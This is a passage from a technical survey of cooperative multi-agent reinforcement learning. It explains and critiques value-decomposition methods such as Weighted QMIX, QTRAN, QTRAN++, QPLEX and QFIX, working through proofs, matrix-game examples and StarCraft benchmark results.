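Huang and colleagues use the three-action game with a prize of 8 but change the payoff for (C, C) from 0 to 7.9. Suppose (C, C) is currently greedy. By direct calculation, the best-fitting $Q_r$ with equal data gives both (C, C) and (A, A) a value of 7.95 and fits every other cell exactly. Only these two joint actions then get any weight. The payoffs of −12 no longer affect the fit, so $Q_{tot}$ can learn to rank (A, A), at 8, above (C, C), at 7.9. A weight of 0 also solves the two-by-two table above, because the lower row stops influencing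 the fit. If $Q_{tot}$ overestimates an untrained joint action so much that the action becomes greedy, it regains full weight and training corrects the estimate.

Huang and colleagues prove that the selected set contains every optimal joint action once $Q_r$ has converged. They also claim that training then reaches the optimum, but their proof shows only that a better $Q_{tot}$ exists whenever the greedy joint action is suboptimal. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds it.

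In their version of this game, CW-QMIX found the prize of 8, while OW-QMIX got only 7.9. They attribute OW-QMIX's failure to its approximations. However, they set its $\alpha$ to 0, which the theorem excludes. Nothing then corrects an overestimate, and OW-QMIX valued two Cs at 16.79. The test therefore gives little evidence about OW-QMIX with a positive $\alpha$.

Huang and colleagues also reran the earlier methods in PyMARL2, a later version of PyMARL with better-tuned settings. These averages over five runs give returns for the hunt and success rates in percent for two SMAC maps and a simulated road intersection:

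| Method | Hunt, penalty 4 | Hunt, penalty 5 | corridor | MMM2 | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0 | 0 | 69 | 98 | 28 |
| CW-QMIX | 16 | 8 | 79 | 92 | 43 |
| OW-QMIX | 8 | 0 | 70 | 98 | 88 |
| POW with QMIX | 40 | 40 | 95 | 98 | 92 |

Weighted QMIX keeps only part of its advantage in the hunt at these higher penalties. If a successful run earns 40, CW-QMIX's averages would fit two successful runs out of five and one out of five. On SMAC, most of the advantage over QMIX disappears, and so does the earlier failure on corridor. The training code's settings therefore seem to matter as much as the weighting on these maps. Even plain VDN reached 87% on corridor, more than either version of Weighted QMIX.

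POW did best or tied for best among the four methods in every column, and it reached 40 in the hunt when added to VDN or QPLEX. POW lengthened training by roughly 15–20%. Giving the other methods equally large networks didn't eliminate its overall advantage, although it helped both versions of Weighted QMIX in the hunt. These results come from POW's developers, who did not include ReMIX in the comparison.

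### Keeping track of the runners-up

The best joint action can change during training, because an action's value depends on how well the team plays afterwards. Jo, Lee and Han (2026) simulated this in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a game in which the team's reward was 8 if both agents chose A, 7 if both chose B and 6 if both chose C. They changed the reward for two As to 6 and for two Cs to 8 once the methods had converged. Weighted QMIX had found the original optimum but did not switch to the new one. QMIX did not find the optimum before or after the change.

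Their method, successive sub-value Q-learning or S2Q, keeps Weighted QMIX's weighting and adds more monotonic value functions. Each additional function learns from targets lowered for the joint actions the earlier functions have chosen, so it ranks the next-best joint action first. In the test game, two additional functions tracked the Bs and the Cs, and $Q_{tot}$ moved to two Cs after the change.

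The additional functions also guide exploration. At each training step, the agents choose one of the value functions, favoring those whose preferred joint action has a higher $Q_{jt}$, and act epsilon-greedily on it. They must all choose the same function, so they communicate during training. After training, each agent can follow its main utility alone, unless the task requires communication. Jo and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on SMAC and on Google Research Football, a simulated football game. Their method adds both extra value functions and a new way of exploring, so the gains can't be attributed to the weighting alone.

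## Transforming the joint value: QTRAN

QTRAN, which appeared a year before Weighted QMIX, also trains an unrestricted joint value $Q_{jt}$ but relates the utilities to it differently. It sums the utilities, as VDN does, but the sum only has to have the same best joint action as $Q_{jt}$ and doesn't have to equal it everywhere. Son and colleagues call this sum the transformed joint action-value, which gives the method its name.

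### Two conditions that imply IGM

QTRAN adds a correction $V$ to the sum:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V(\mathbf{h})$$

The correction is the same for every joint action at a given joint history, so it doesn't affect what the agents choose. Let $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ be the greedy joint action. Theorem 1 of the QTRAN paper shows that the utilities satisfy IGM for $Q_{jt}$ if

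$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}}) = Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \geq Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \ \text{ for every other } \mathbf{a}$$

The proof is one line. For any joint action $\mathbf{a}$,

$$Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}}) = Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \geq Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \geq Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$$

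The outer steps follow from the two conditions, and the middle step holds because the greedy joint action maximizes any sum of utilities. So no joint action has a higher $Q_{jt}$ than the greedy one.

Son and colleagues define the correction as $V(\mathbf{h}) = \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_i Q_i(h_i, \bar{a}_i)$. With this definition, the equality reduces to $Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}}) = \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, which is already IGM, and computing the maximum would require searching all joint actions. But the proof works for any $V$ that depends only on the joint history, so QTRAN can learn $V$ with a network and check the inequality on sampled joint actions instead.

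### Why the sum needs a correction

The correction matters when agents see different things. Suppose two agents each see a different lamp, which is red or green, and the most the team can earn is 10 if the lamps have the same colour and 0 if they don't. Without $V$, the agents' highest utilities would have to add up to these amounts. They can't, because each agent's highest utility depends only on the colour it sees. The two same-colour cases together include each agent's red value and green value once, and so do the two mixed cases, so both pairs must have the same total. But the required totals are 20 and 0. $V$ depends on both agents' histories, so it can make up the difference.

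If every agent sees the full state, $V$ can be zero, because each utility can include an equal share of the difference. Son and colleagues call $V$ a state value, although Amato points out that it takes histories as input. $V$ can't solve the private coin example from the section on IGM, where the best action itself depends on something the acting agent hasn't seen.

### Which joint values meet the conditions

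IGM alone doesn't guarantee that the two conditions hold. The table with the −50 has values of 10 for $(a_0, b_0)$, −50 for $(a_0, b_1)$, 3 for $(a_1, b_0)$ and 9 for $(a_1, b_1)$. Utilities of 1 for $a_0$ and $b_0$ and 0 for the other actions satisfy IGM, and the equality then requires $V = 8$. But $Q_{tot}$ for $(a_1, b_1)$ is then 8, which breaks the inequality because the table's value is 9. If the utilities are halved, both conditions hold. $V$ becomes 9, and $Q_{tot}$ is 10 for $(a_0, b_0)$, 9.5 for $(a_0, b_1)$ and $(a_1, b_0)$, and 9 for $(a_1, b_1)$.

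Son and colleagues prove that a small enough scaling factor always works, because shrinking the utilities moves $Q_{tot}$ for every joint action closer to the maximum. If there are finitely many histories, the smallest factor required for any one of them works for all.

Two later papers dispute how much QTRAN's proofs establish. Amato argues that they show only that QTRAN satisfies IGM, not that it can represent every value that does. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that Son and colleagues show only that one suitable rescaling exists, not that the conditions hold under every rescaling. But one is enough, because QTRAN can use the rescaled utilities.

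The more serious gap is that the proof assumes a single best joint action. In the buzzer game, the team earns 1 if at least one of two agents presses. The inequality requires $Q_{tot}$ to be at least 1 when only one agent presses, and $Q_{tot}$ is exactly 1 when both do. Pressing and waiting must therefore have the same utility, so both agents may wait. A monotonic function represents this game exactly, so under the subset reading of IGM, QTRAN's exact conditions do not cover everything that monotonic mixing does. This matters little in practice, because an arbitrarily small violation of the inequality lets both agents prefer to press.

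### Three networks and three losses

QTRAN jointly trains a utility network for each agent and two networks for the team, one for $Q_{jt}$ and one for $V$. The $Q_{jt}$ network takes a joint action as input and outputs that action's value. To keep the two team networks small, Son and colleagues feed them the sum of hidden features from the agents' networks, so the input size doesn't grow with the number of agents. They acknowledge that this sharing reduces expressive power somewhat.

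The total loss is $L_{td} + \lambda_{opt} L_{opt} + \lambda_{nopt} L_{nopt}$, where the two $\lambda$s are fixed weights. The first term trains $Q_{jt}$ by ordinary temporal-difference learning:

$$L_{td} = \big(Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - y\big)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma\, Q^{-}_{jt}(\mathbf{h}', \bar{\mathbf{a}}')$$

Target networks provide both the next greedy joint action and its value. The other two terms train the utilities and $V$ to meet the equality and the inequality:

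$$L_{opt} = \big(Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}}) - \hat{Q}_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}})\big)^2, \qquad L_{nopt} = \big(\min\big[Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \hat{Q}_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}),\ 0\big]\big)^2$$

The hat marks $Q_{jt}$ as a constant in these two losses, so minimizing them cannot distort $Q_{jt}$ to make it easier to match. $L_{nopt}$ uses the joint action the team took. $L_{opt}$ uses the greedy joint action at the same joint history, even if the team did something else. This is because exploring agents seldom all act greedily at once, and waiting for such samples would take too long.

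The three-action game shows how these losses avoid relative overgeneralization. The payoff is 8 if both agents choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose $Q_{jt}$ has learned these payoffs, $V$ is zero, and both agents have a utility of −3 for A and 0 for B. $Q_{tot}$ for (A, A) is −6, which is 14 below its payoff, so $L_{nopt}$ is 196 and training raises both utilities for A. For (A, B), $Q_{tot}$ is −3, which is 9 above its payoff, so $L_{nopt}$ is zero and the −12 payoff doesn't lower the utility for A. The utilities for A keep rising until A becomes the greedy action, and $L_{opt}$ then holds their sum at 8.

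Ignoring overestimates in this way resembles optimistic weighting with $\alpha = 0$, except that $L_{opt}$ corrects an overestimate as soon as it makes a joint action greedy.

### The learned values in the three-action game

After 20,000 steps of random play, QTRAN's $Q_{jt}$ was within 0.02 of every payoff. Agent 1's utilities were 3.84 for A, −2.06 for B and −2.25 for C, and agent 2's were 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29. Both agents therefore choose A and earn 8, whereas VDN and QMIX settled for 0. Both agents see everything in this game, so $V$ is zero, and Theorem 1 can be checked by subtracting $Q_{jt}$ from the sum of the utilities:

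| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0.00 | 18.14 | 18.14 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 14.11 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 13.93 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The gap is zero at the greedy joint action and positive everywhere else, as the theorem requires. It is largest where only one agent plays A, because a sum that ranks A first cannot also represent those payoffs.

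QTRAN also found the best joint action in all 310 of the random three-by-three tables on which VDN and QMIX often failed. In separate experiments, *Beyond Monotonicity* found that QTRAN accurately recovered the payoffs of two small games, one of them a version of the three-action game with a prize of 12. These tests show that the losses work when the data cover every joint action, which is easy to arrange with nine cells.

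### A weak signal, and QTRAN-alt

The inequality barely constrains $Q_{tot}$ for joint actions that are not greedy. In the learned table, $Q_{tot}$ for (A, B) is 6.13, although that joint action has a reward of −12. A value of 7.99 would also have satisfied the condition. If $Q_{tot}$ is nearly as high for a bad joint action as for the best one, a small network error can reverse their order. Son and colleagues found that the condition was often too loose, which made training slow or unstable.

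They therefore propose a second version, QTRAN-alt, and call the original QTRAN-base. QTRAN-alt replaces the inequality with a stronger condition. For every agent $i$ and every joint action other than the greedy one,

$$\min_{a'_i}\Big[Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, a'_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, a'_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\Big] = 0$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. Holding those actions fixed, one looks at everything agent $i$ could have done instead. $Q_{tot}$ may not be too low for any of these alternatives and must be exactly right for at least one. In a two-agent table of gaps, every row and every column must then contain a zero. The learned table almost meets this condition already. Lowering agent 1's utility for B by 0.23 and for C by 0.05 is enough, and the large gaps remain.

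The new loss is the square of this minimum, averaged over the agents. Computing it requires $Q_{jt}$ for every alternative action of an agent, so each agent has a counterfactual network that outputs these values in one pass, given its teammates' actions.

The difference between QTRAN-base and QTRAN-alt is clearer in a game with 21 actions per agent, where the payoffs have a broad peak of 5 and a narrow peak of 10. VDN and QMIX settled on the lower peak, while both versions of QTRAN found the higher one. With QTRAN-base, the sum of utilities was close to the maximum for every joint action. QTRAN-alt separated the best joint action from the others much more clearly.

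According to Theorem 2, suitable utilities for QTRAN-alt exist whenever they exist for QTRAN-base. The proof works for two agents, but its extension to larger teams fails. Suppose three agents can each stay or switch. The team gets 0 if all stay, −1 if agent 1 and exactly one teammate switch, and −10 otherwise. Since $Q_{tot}$ may not fall below −1 in the two cases worth −1, no agent's switch can lower it by more than 1, and all three switches together can lower it by at most 2. When both teammates switch, $Q_{tot}$ is at least 8 too high whatever agent 1 does, so the minimum over agent 1's actions cannot be zero. Training can reduce the loss in such a task but cannot eliminate it.

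### Sharing a resource and hunting in pairs

Son and colleagues tested QTRAN on two larger tasks. In Gaussian squeeze, ten agents each choose a level of resource use from 0 to 9. Agent $i$'s level counts with a factor $s_i$ between 0 and 0.2, so total use is $x = \sum_i s_i a_i$, and the team earns

$$G(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} x\, e^{-(x - \mu_k)^2 / \sigma_k^2}$$

When the reward has a single peak at $\mu = 8$, an agent should use more if the total is below the peak and less if it is above, so its best action depends on what the others do. All the methods still reached the optimum when exploration decreased over time, and QTRAN got there fastest. When the agents kept acting at random during training, QTRAN learned much the same policy, but VDN and QMIX did far worse. Son and colleagues explain that with less exploration, most of the data come from near the current policy, where a constrained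 function can still fit well.

The harder version adds a second peak, which is wider and so easier to find, but its reward is only about 5 instead of 8. VDN and QMIX learned suboptimal policies here. Both versions of QTRAN achieved considerably higher rewards, and QTRAN-alt was the more stable of the two.

The second task was the hunt in which the team is penalized when a predator corners a prey alone. With two predators, both versions of QTRAN learned to cooperate at penalties of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but QTRAN-base learned more slowly, and the gap widened as the penalty rose. With four predators and two prey, QTRAN-alt scored higher at the two lower penalties, and QTRAN-base took longer to earn any positive reward. At a penalty of 1.5, QTRAN-base earned no positive reward in ten million steps, while QTRAN-alt's score was still rising at the end.

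VDN, QMIX and a deep version of hysteretic Q-learning all did worse than QTRAN in all six settings. Hysteretic Q-learning beat VDN and QMIX in an easier setting but earned about zero with two predators and a penalty of 1.5. QTRAN-base's failure is striking because four predators with five actions each have only 625 joint actions. The theorem applies to this task as much as to the three-action game, so the difficulty must be in meeting its conditions through training.

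### Poor results on StarCraft

On SMAC, QTRAN did worse than the methods it was meant to improve on. Rashid and colleagues tested it on three scenarios in their journal paper on QMIX. It failed to reach a good win rate on 3s5z and took much longer than VDN and QMIX to learn 2s3z. Because it barely beat independent Q-learning on these fairly easy scenarios, they didn't test it on the rest of the benchmark.

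QMIX's developers tuned QTRAN for this comparison. They tried two architectures and two sizes for the $Q_{jt}$ network, with three weights on the non-optimal loss for each, and reported the best combination. In preliminary runs, QTRAN-base was slightly better and more stable than QTRAN-alt, the reverse of the result on the hunt. Mahajan and colleagues also found QTRAN-alt weaker than QTRAN-base on SMAC.

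Rashid and colleagues attribute the poor results to the gap between the theorem and the losses. The theorem requires its conditions to hold exactly for every joint action. Enforcing them would mean solving a linear optimization problem with one constraint per joint action, which takes far too much computation for a team of eight, so QTRAN adds squared penalties and reduces them by gradient descent on samples. The greedy joint action is therefore sure to maximize $Q_{jt}$ only once the penalties are close enough to zero, and until then the targets can be too low.

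In *QPLEX*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism and use it to argue for building IGM into the network itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes QTRAN as more expressive than the simpler methods but harder to optimize.

### QTRAN++

Son and colleagues accepted the criticism and changed both the losses and the networks in *QTRAN++* (2020). The new losses add an upper limit, so that $Q_{tot}$ for a non-greedy joint action should lie between its own $Q_{jt}$ and that of the greedy action. Suppose $Q_{tot}$ in the three-action game is 9 for (A, A), the greedy action, and 8.5 for (A, B). QTRAN's losses lower the 9 towards 8 but do not lower the 8.5, so (A, B) may end up greedy. QTRAN++ also lowers the 8.5 towards 8. If a sampled joint action has a higher $Q_{jt}$ than the greedy one, the loss fits $Q_{tot}$ to that value directly, which helps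 the better action become greedy.

QTRAN++ also stops treating $Q_{jt}$ as a constant in these losses, except in the upper limit. Training then moves $Q_{jt}$ and $Q_{tot}$ towards each other, which avoids a $Q_{jt}$ that is accurate but very hard for $Q_{tot}$ to approximate.

$Q_{jt}$ becomes the sum of two mixing networks that take the utilities as inputs. One can have weights of either sign, and the other is monotonic like QMIX's. The monotonic part favours utilities whose greedy joint action also has a high $Q_{jt}$. Using the utilities as inputs restricts $Q_{jt}$, since two actions of an agent with the same utility must now have the same $Q_{jt}$.

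The last change replaces the sum in $Q_{tot}$ with monotonic mixing. Theorem 1 survives this, because its proof requires only that the greedy joint action maximizes $Q_{tot}$. QTRAN++ uses one version of $Q_{tot}$, called a head, for each agent:

$$Q_{tot}^{(i)} = Q_i + f_s^{(i)}\big(\text{the other agents' utilities}\big)$$

Each $f_s^{(i)}$ is monotonic and depends on the state, but agent $i$'s own utility always counts with a weight of 1. The purpose is to prevent a bias that arises when the mixing weights depend on a state that the agents cannot see. Son and colleagues illustrate it with a game that has two equally likely hidden states:

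| Actions | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A, B or B, A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B, B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Agents that can't see the state should both play A. Depending on the initial values, QMIX sometimes learned weights that ignored agent 2 in state 1 and agent 1 in state 2. Agent 1 then learned only from state 1 and chose A, while agent 2 learned only from state 2 and chose B, so the team averaged 1.5. VDN and QTRAN++ always found the right actions, VDN because its weights cannot change with the state.

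On SMAC, Son and colleagues compared QTRAN++ with VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and both versions of Weighted QMIX, using five runs per method. Some settings had the usual rewards, and others also penalized the team when its own units took damage. QTRAN++ had the highest win rate overall under both kinds of reward, and no other method was consistently second. The original QTRAN again did poorly in several settings. In the hardest battles with penalties, QMIX's units learned to run from the enemy, while QTRAN++'s units stayed and fought.

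Son and colleagues also removed QTRAN++'s changes one at a time in three settings. In one setting, the win rate fell clearly when they went back to QTRAN's losses, to a constant $Q_{jt}$ or to a single head. In another, it fell clearly when they replaced the mixing networks in $Q_{jt}$ with an ordinary network. QTRAN's weakness on SMAC therefore came partly from its losses and partly from its networks. The comparison did not include QPLEX. QTRAN++ still enforces its conditions through penalties, so, like QTRAN, it doesn't guarantee IGM for $Q_{jt}$ during training.

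## Representing every value that satisfies the condition: QPLEX and QFIX

Wang and colleagues designed QPLEX to guarantee IGM through its structure, as VDN and QMIX do but QTRAN does not. Unlike VDN and QMIX, QPLEX can represent every joint action-value that satisfies IGM if its networks are large enough. QFIX can too, and it has a much simpler form.

### Values and advantages

QPLEX splits every action-value into two parts, an idea from dueling networks, a design for single-agent Q-learning. The state value $V$ is the highest action-value available, and the advantage $A$ is the difference between an action's value and that maximum. For the team, they are

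$$V(\mathbf{h}) = \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - V(\mathbf{h})$$

Each agent $i$ has a state value $V_i$ and advantages $A_i$ of its own, which follow in the same way from its utilities $Q_i$ and its history $h_i$.

The best action has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. In the three-action game, where the payoffs are 8, −12 and 0, the state value is 8 and the joint advantages are 0, −20 and −8.

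The state value is the same for all actions, so it has no influence on which one ranks highest. IGM therefore constrains only the advantages. Baisero and colleagues prove that utilities satisfy IGM if and only if, at every joint history,

$$A(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = 0 \iff A_i(h_i, a_i) = 0 \ \text{ for every agent } i$$

Under the equality reading of IGM, a joint action is best for the team exactly when each agent's part of it is best according to that agent's own utility. The subset reading requires only that individually best actions combine into a best joint action.

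Wang and colleagues' original version left out that direction. Baisero and colleagues give an example in which two agents each have two equally good actions, but the team gets 0 if the actions match and −1 if they don't. These values meet the original constraints, yet agents that choose between their tied actions independently can get −1. The error affects only the written constraints, because QPLEX's mixing function rules this case out.

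### How QPLEX combines the utilities

Each agent has a recurrent network that outputs its utilities, as in QMIX. QPLEX first splits these utilities into $V_i(h_i)$, their maximum over actions, and $A_i(h_i, a_i)$, the utility of each action minus that maximum.

A transformation network then rescales both parts with information from the whole team. For each agent it outputs a positive weight $w_i(\mathbf{h})$ and an offset $b_i(\mathbf{h})$ of either sign:

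$$V_i(\mathbf{h}) = V_i(h_i)\, w_i(\mathbf{h}) + b_i(\mathbf{h}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_i(\mathbf{h}, a_i) = A_i(h_i, a_i)\, w_i(\mathbf{h})$$

Since the weight is positive, the agent's ranking of its actions stays the same. The offset serves the same purpose as QTRAN's correction $V$ and lets the team's state value depend on combinations of histories that no single agent has seen.

Finally, a mixing network adds up the state values and takes a weighted sum of the advantages:

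$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i(\mathbf{h}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, A_i(\mathbf{h}, a_i), \qquad \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) > 0$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ may depend on the whole joint action, so the same action by one agent can reduce the team's value by a lot or a little depending on what its teammates do. QPLEX computes the weights with a multi-head attention module. Each head multiplies two factors between 0 and 1 by a positive number, and the weight is the sum of these products.

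IGM follows directly. If every agent takes a highest-utility action, all the advantages are zero and $Q_{tot}$ equals the sum of the state values. If any agent deviates, at least one advantage is negative, and a positive weight keeps it negative, so $Q_{tot}$ is lower. The maximum of $Q_{tot}$ is therefore just the sum of the state values, and the learning target doesn't need the $\lambda_i$ at all:

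$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i(\mathbf{h}')$$

### The three-action game with QPLEX

Suppose both agents have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Each agent's state value is 1, and its advantages are 0 for A and −1 for the other two actions. With $w_i = 1$ and $b_i = 3$, the team's state value is $4 + 4 = 8$. These weights on the advantages then reproduce the payoffs:

| Actions | Individual advantages | Weights | Joint advantage | $Q_{tot}$ |
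|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0, 0 | any | 0 | 8 |
| A, B | 0, −1 | 20 on agent 2 | −20 | −12 |
| B, B | −1, −1 | 4 and 4 | −8 | 0 |

The other cells work the same way. Agent 2's choice of B has a weight of 20 if agent 1 plays A and 4 if agent 1 plays B.

If the weights could depend only on the joint history, agent 2 would need a weight of 20 in both cases, and so would agent 1 by symmetry. If both agents chose B, the joint advantage would then be −40 and $Q_{tot}$ would be −32 instead of 0. Qatten, an earlier method, uses this restricted form, which is a weighted sum of utilities. QPLEX differs because its weights also depend on the joint action.

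### Proof that the factorization is complete

Take any joint action-value $Q$ with utilities that satisfy IGM. QPLEX can match it by setting every $w_i$ to 1, choosing offsets that make the state values add up to $V(\mathbf{h})$, and giving every agent the same weight

$$\lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{A(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})}{\sum_{j} A_j(h_j, a_j)}$$

whenever the denominator is not zero. For such joint actions at least one agent has deviated from its best action, so by IGM the numerator is negative too, and the ratio is positive as required. The weighted sum of the advantages is then exactly $A(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$. If the denominator is zero, every agent plays a best action, the joint advantage is zero and any positive weight will do.

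Wang and colleagues' published proof uses a different weight, which fails when only some agents deviate. The proof splits the joint advantage equally among the agents and divides each share by that agent's own advantage to get its weight. For (A, B) in the example, agent 2's share is −10 and its weight is 10. Agent 1's advantage is zero, so its share is lost whatever its weight, and $Q_{tot}$ is −2 instead of −12. Using the weight of 20 from the formula above fixes the proof without changing the method.

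The first of two qualifications concerns ties. In the buzzer game, one press is enough to earn the team 1, so a single press must have exactly the same value as two. Agents that both prefer to press satisfy the subset reading, but QPLEX would need a weight of zero to represent this tie. Its weights are positive, so it can only get arbitrarily close to equal values.

The other is about the networks. Wang and colleagues rely on a theorem that large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function, but the weights in the proof can be discontinuous. Baisero and colleagues therefore use a weaker theorem that covers all measurable functions, which include any value function likely to come up in practice. The guarantee still doesn't specify how large the network has to be. A large team has billions of joint actions, and a network of realistic size can only learn weights for all of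 them if the weights follow some pattern.

### Small games

Wang and colleagues trained QPLEX on the three-action game with equal data on every cell of the payoff table, and its values were within 0.2 of every payoff. They also made the game harder by raising the payoff from 0 to 6 when both agents choose B or both choose C. QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX still found the joint action worth 8, while VDN, QMIX and Qatten ended up with joint actions worth less.

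The harder version tests representation better than the original. By direct calculation, the best monotonic fit that ranks A first has a total squared error of 486, while ranking A last allows an error of 344. So, unlike in the original game, the monotonicity constraint itself leads to the wrong choice.

In this game, a network for $\lambda_i$ with three layers and ten attention heads learned faster than smaller ones, because distinguishing a payoff of 8 from one of 6 alongside penalties of −12 requires precise values.

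A third test had two states, a single reward and two agents that always explored at random. The estimates of VDN, QMIX and Qatten grew without limit, while those of QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX converged to the correct values. This agrees with the team's theoretical work on VDN, where Wang and colleagues found that richer classes of joint values can improve convergence.

### StarCraft, online and offline

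The main experiments covered the 14 standard SMAC maps and three new ones, with six runs per method and two million steps per run. Wang and colleagues report that QPLEX's median win rate, averaged over the 17 maps, was at least ten percentage points higher than that of any other method. At its peak, QPLEX was the best method on eight maps, where "best" required a lead of only one battle in 32, and worse than another method on two. Later in training it was best on five, as other methods also approached a 100% win rate on the easy maps.

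The largest gap, more than 30 points, came on the new map 5s10z, with five Stalkers and ten Zealots on each side. QPLEX's Zealots formed a line that protected the Stalkers behind them, but QMIX's didn't, and its Stalkers had to fight at close range. QTRAN had the lowest average of all the methods, and Weighted QMIX did about as well as QMIX.

Wang and colleagues also trained the methods offline, on a fixed set of recorded battles. They recorded 20,000 or 50,000 episodes on each of six maps while QMIX or VDN was learning, so the data ranged from random play to win rates of 81–98%. Such varied data should favour an expressive method, because the method must accurately fit the values of many joint actions that the final policy would never choose. QPLEX did best overall. QMIX and Qatten were sometimes unstable, VDN did poorly, and QTRAN did well on some maps.

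Several variants help to locate the source of the gains:

- QMIX with about as many parameters as QPLEX did no better than ordinary QMIX, so size alone doesn't explain the lead.
- QPLEX with a single plain layer in place of the attention module performed about as well as the full version.
- Extra layers for $\lambda_i$ slowed learning slightly on StarCraft, the opposite of the matrix game.
- QPLEX without either the attention module or the transformation still clearly beat QTRAN, and adding the transformation to QTRAN hardly improved it.

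These comparisons support the dueling structure. They are weaker evidence for completeness, which the usual StarCraft code lacks because its weights depend only on the state. If a single plain layer is enough, the maps probably don't require most of what a complete factorization adds.

The predator-prey results raise a similar doubt. QPLEX had failed at this task in Weighted QMIX's experiments, but solved it when Wang and colleagues reduced exploration over one million steps instead of 50,000. QMIX also solved it under this schedule, though more slowly, so longer exploration made up for QMIX's limited mixing function on this task.

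### QFIX: one weight for the whole team

QPLEX applies two positive weights to each advantage, $w_i$ and $\lambda_i$, and Baisero and colleagues ask which of its parts completeness really requires. Their answer is a single positive weight and an offset:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, f(A_1, \dots, A_n) + b(\mathbf{h}), \qquad w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) > 0$$

Here $f$ can be any function of the individual advantages that is zero when they are all zero and negative otherwise. Their sum is the simplest choice.

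At the greedy joint action, $f$ is zero and $Q$ equals $b(\mathbf{h})$. $Q$ is lower for any worse combination of actions, so IGM holds. Setting $b(\mathbf{h})$ to the maximum of a given value that satisfies IGM, and $w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ to the joint advantage divided by $f$, represents that value. In the three-action game with $f$ as the sum, this gives $b = 8$ and the same weights as before, 20 and 4.

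An existing method can supply $f$. Its joint advantage, $A_{base} = Q_{base} - \max Q_{base}$, is already zero at the greedy joint action and negative elsewhere. QFIX therefore puts a small correcting layer on top of VDN or QMIX:

$$Q_{FIX}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, A_{base}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) + b(\mathbf{h})$$

The main variants are as follows, where $g$ is QMIX's mixing function:

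| Variant | Joint value |
|---|---|
| QFIX-sum (on VDN) | $w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \sum_i A_i + b(\mathbf{h})$ |
| QFIX-mono (on QMIX) | $w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\,\big[g(Q_1, \dots, Q_n) - g(V_1, \dots, V_n)\big] + b(\mathbf{h})$ |
| QFIX-lin | $\sum_i w_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, A_i + b(\mathbf{h})$ |

QFIX-lin has one weight per agent, like QPLEX, but without the transformation. It includes QFIX-sum as the case where all weights are equal, so it is also complete. QFIX-mono needs a mixing function $g$ that strictly increases with each utility. If $g$ is flat in places, a worse joint action can have a base advantage of zero, and no weight can lower its value.

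In practice, Baisero and colleagues train an additive version, Q+FIX, which keeps the base value and learns a correction to it:

$$Q_{+FIX}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = Q_{base}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) + w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, A_{base}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) + b(\mathbf{h}), \qquad w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) > -1$$

It can represent the same values as QFIX if every weight is 1 lower, so 20 and 4 become 19 and 3. If $w$ and $b$ are zero, it is the base method. Baisero and colleagues found that this form performs much better in practice.

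One reason is that the additive form allows an implementation detail that QPLEX also uses. Training treats the advantages in the correction as constants when it computes how the error should change the utilities, so the error affects the utilities only through $Q_{base}$, as in plain VDN or QMIX. In QPLEX, the update to a utility likewise scales with $w_i$ and not with $\lambda_i$. Wang and colleagues justify this step by the stability of the maximum in dueling networks, but Baisero and colleagues find that argument unclear. They suggest instead that the step protects the utilities from extreme weights. Without it, a weight close to its lower limit would leave the error with almost no effect on the chosen actions' utilities, and a very large weight would let the advantages dominate the update.

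QFIX can also use the true state. If $w$ and $b$ depend on both the joint history and the state, QFIX satisfies IGM and is complete after averaging over the states possible given the joint history. If they depend on the state alone, QFIX still satisfies IGM but is no longer complete.

### QFIX compared with QPLEX

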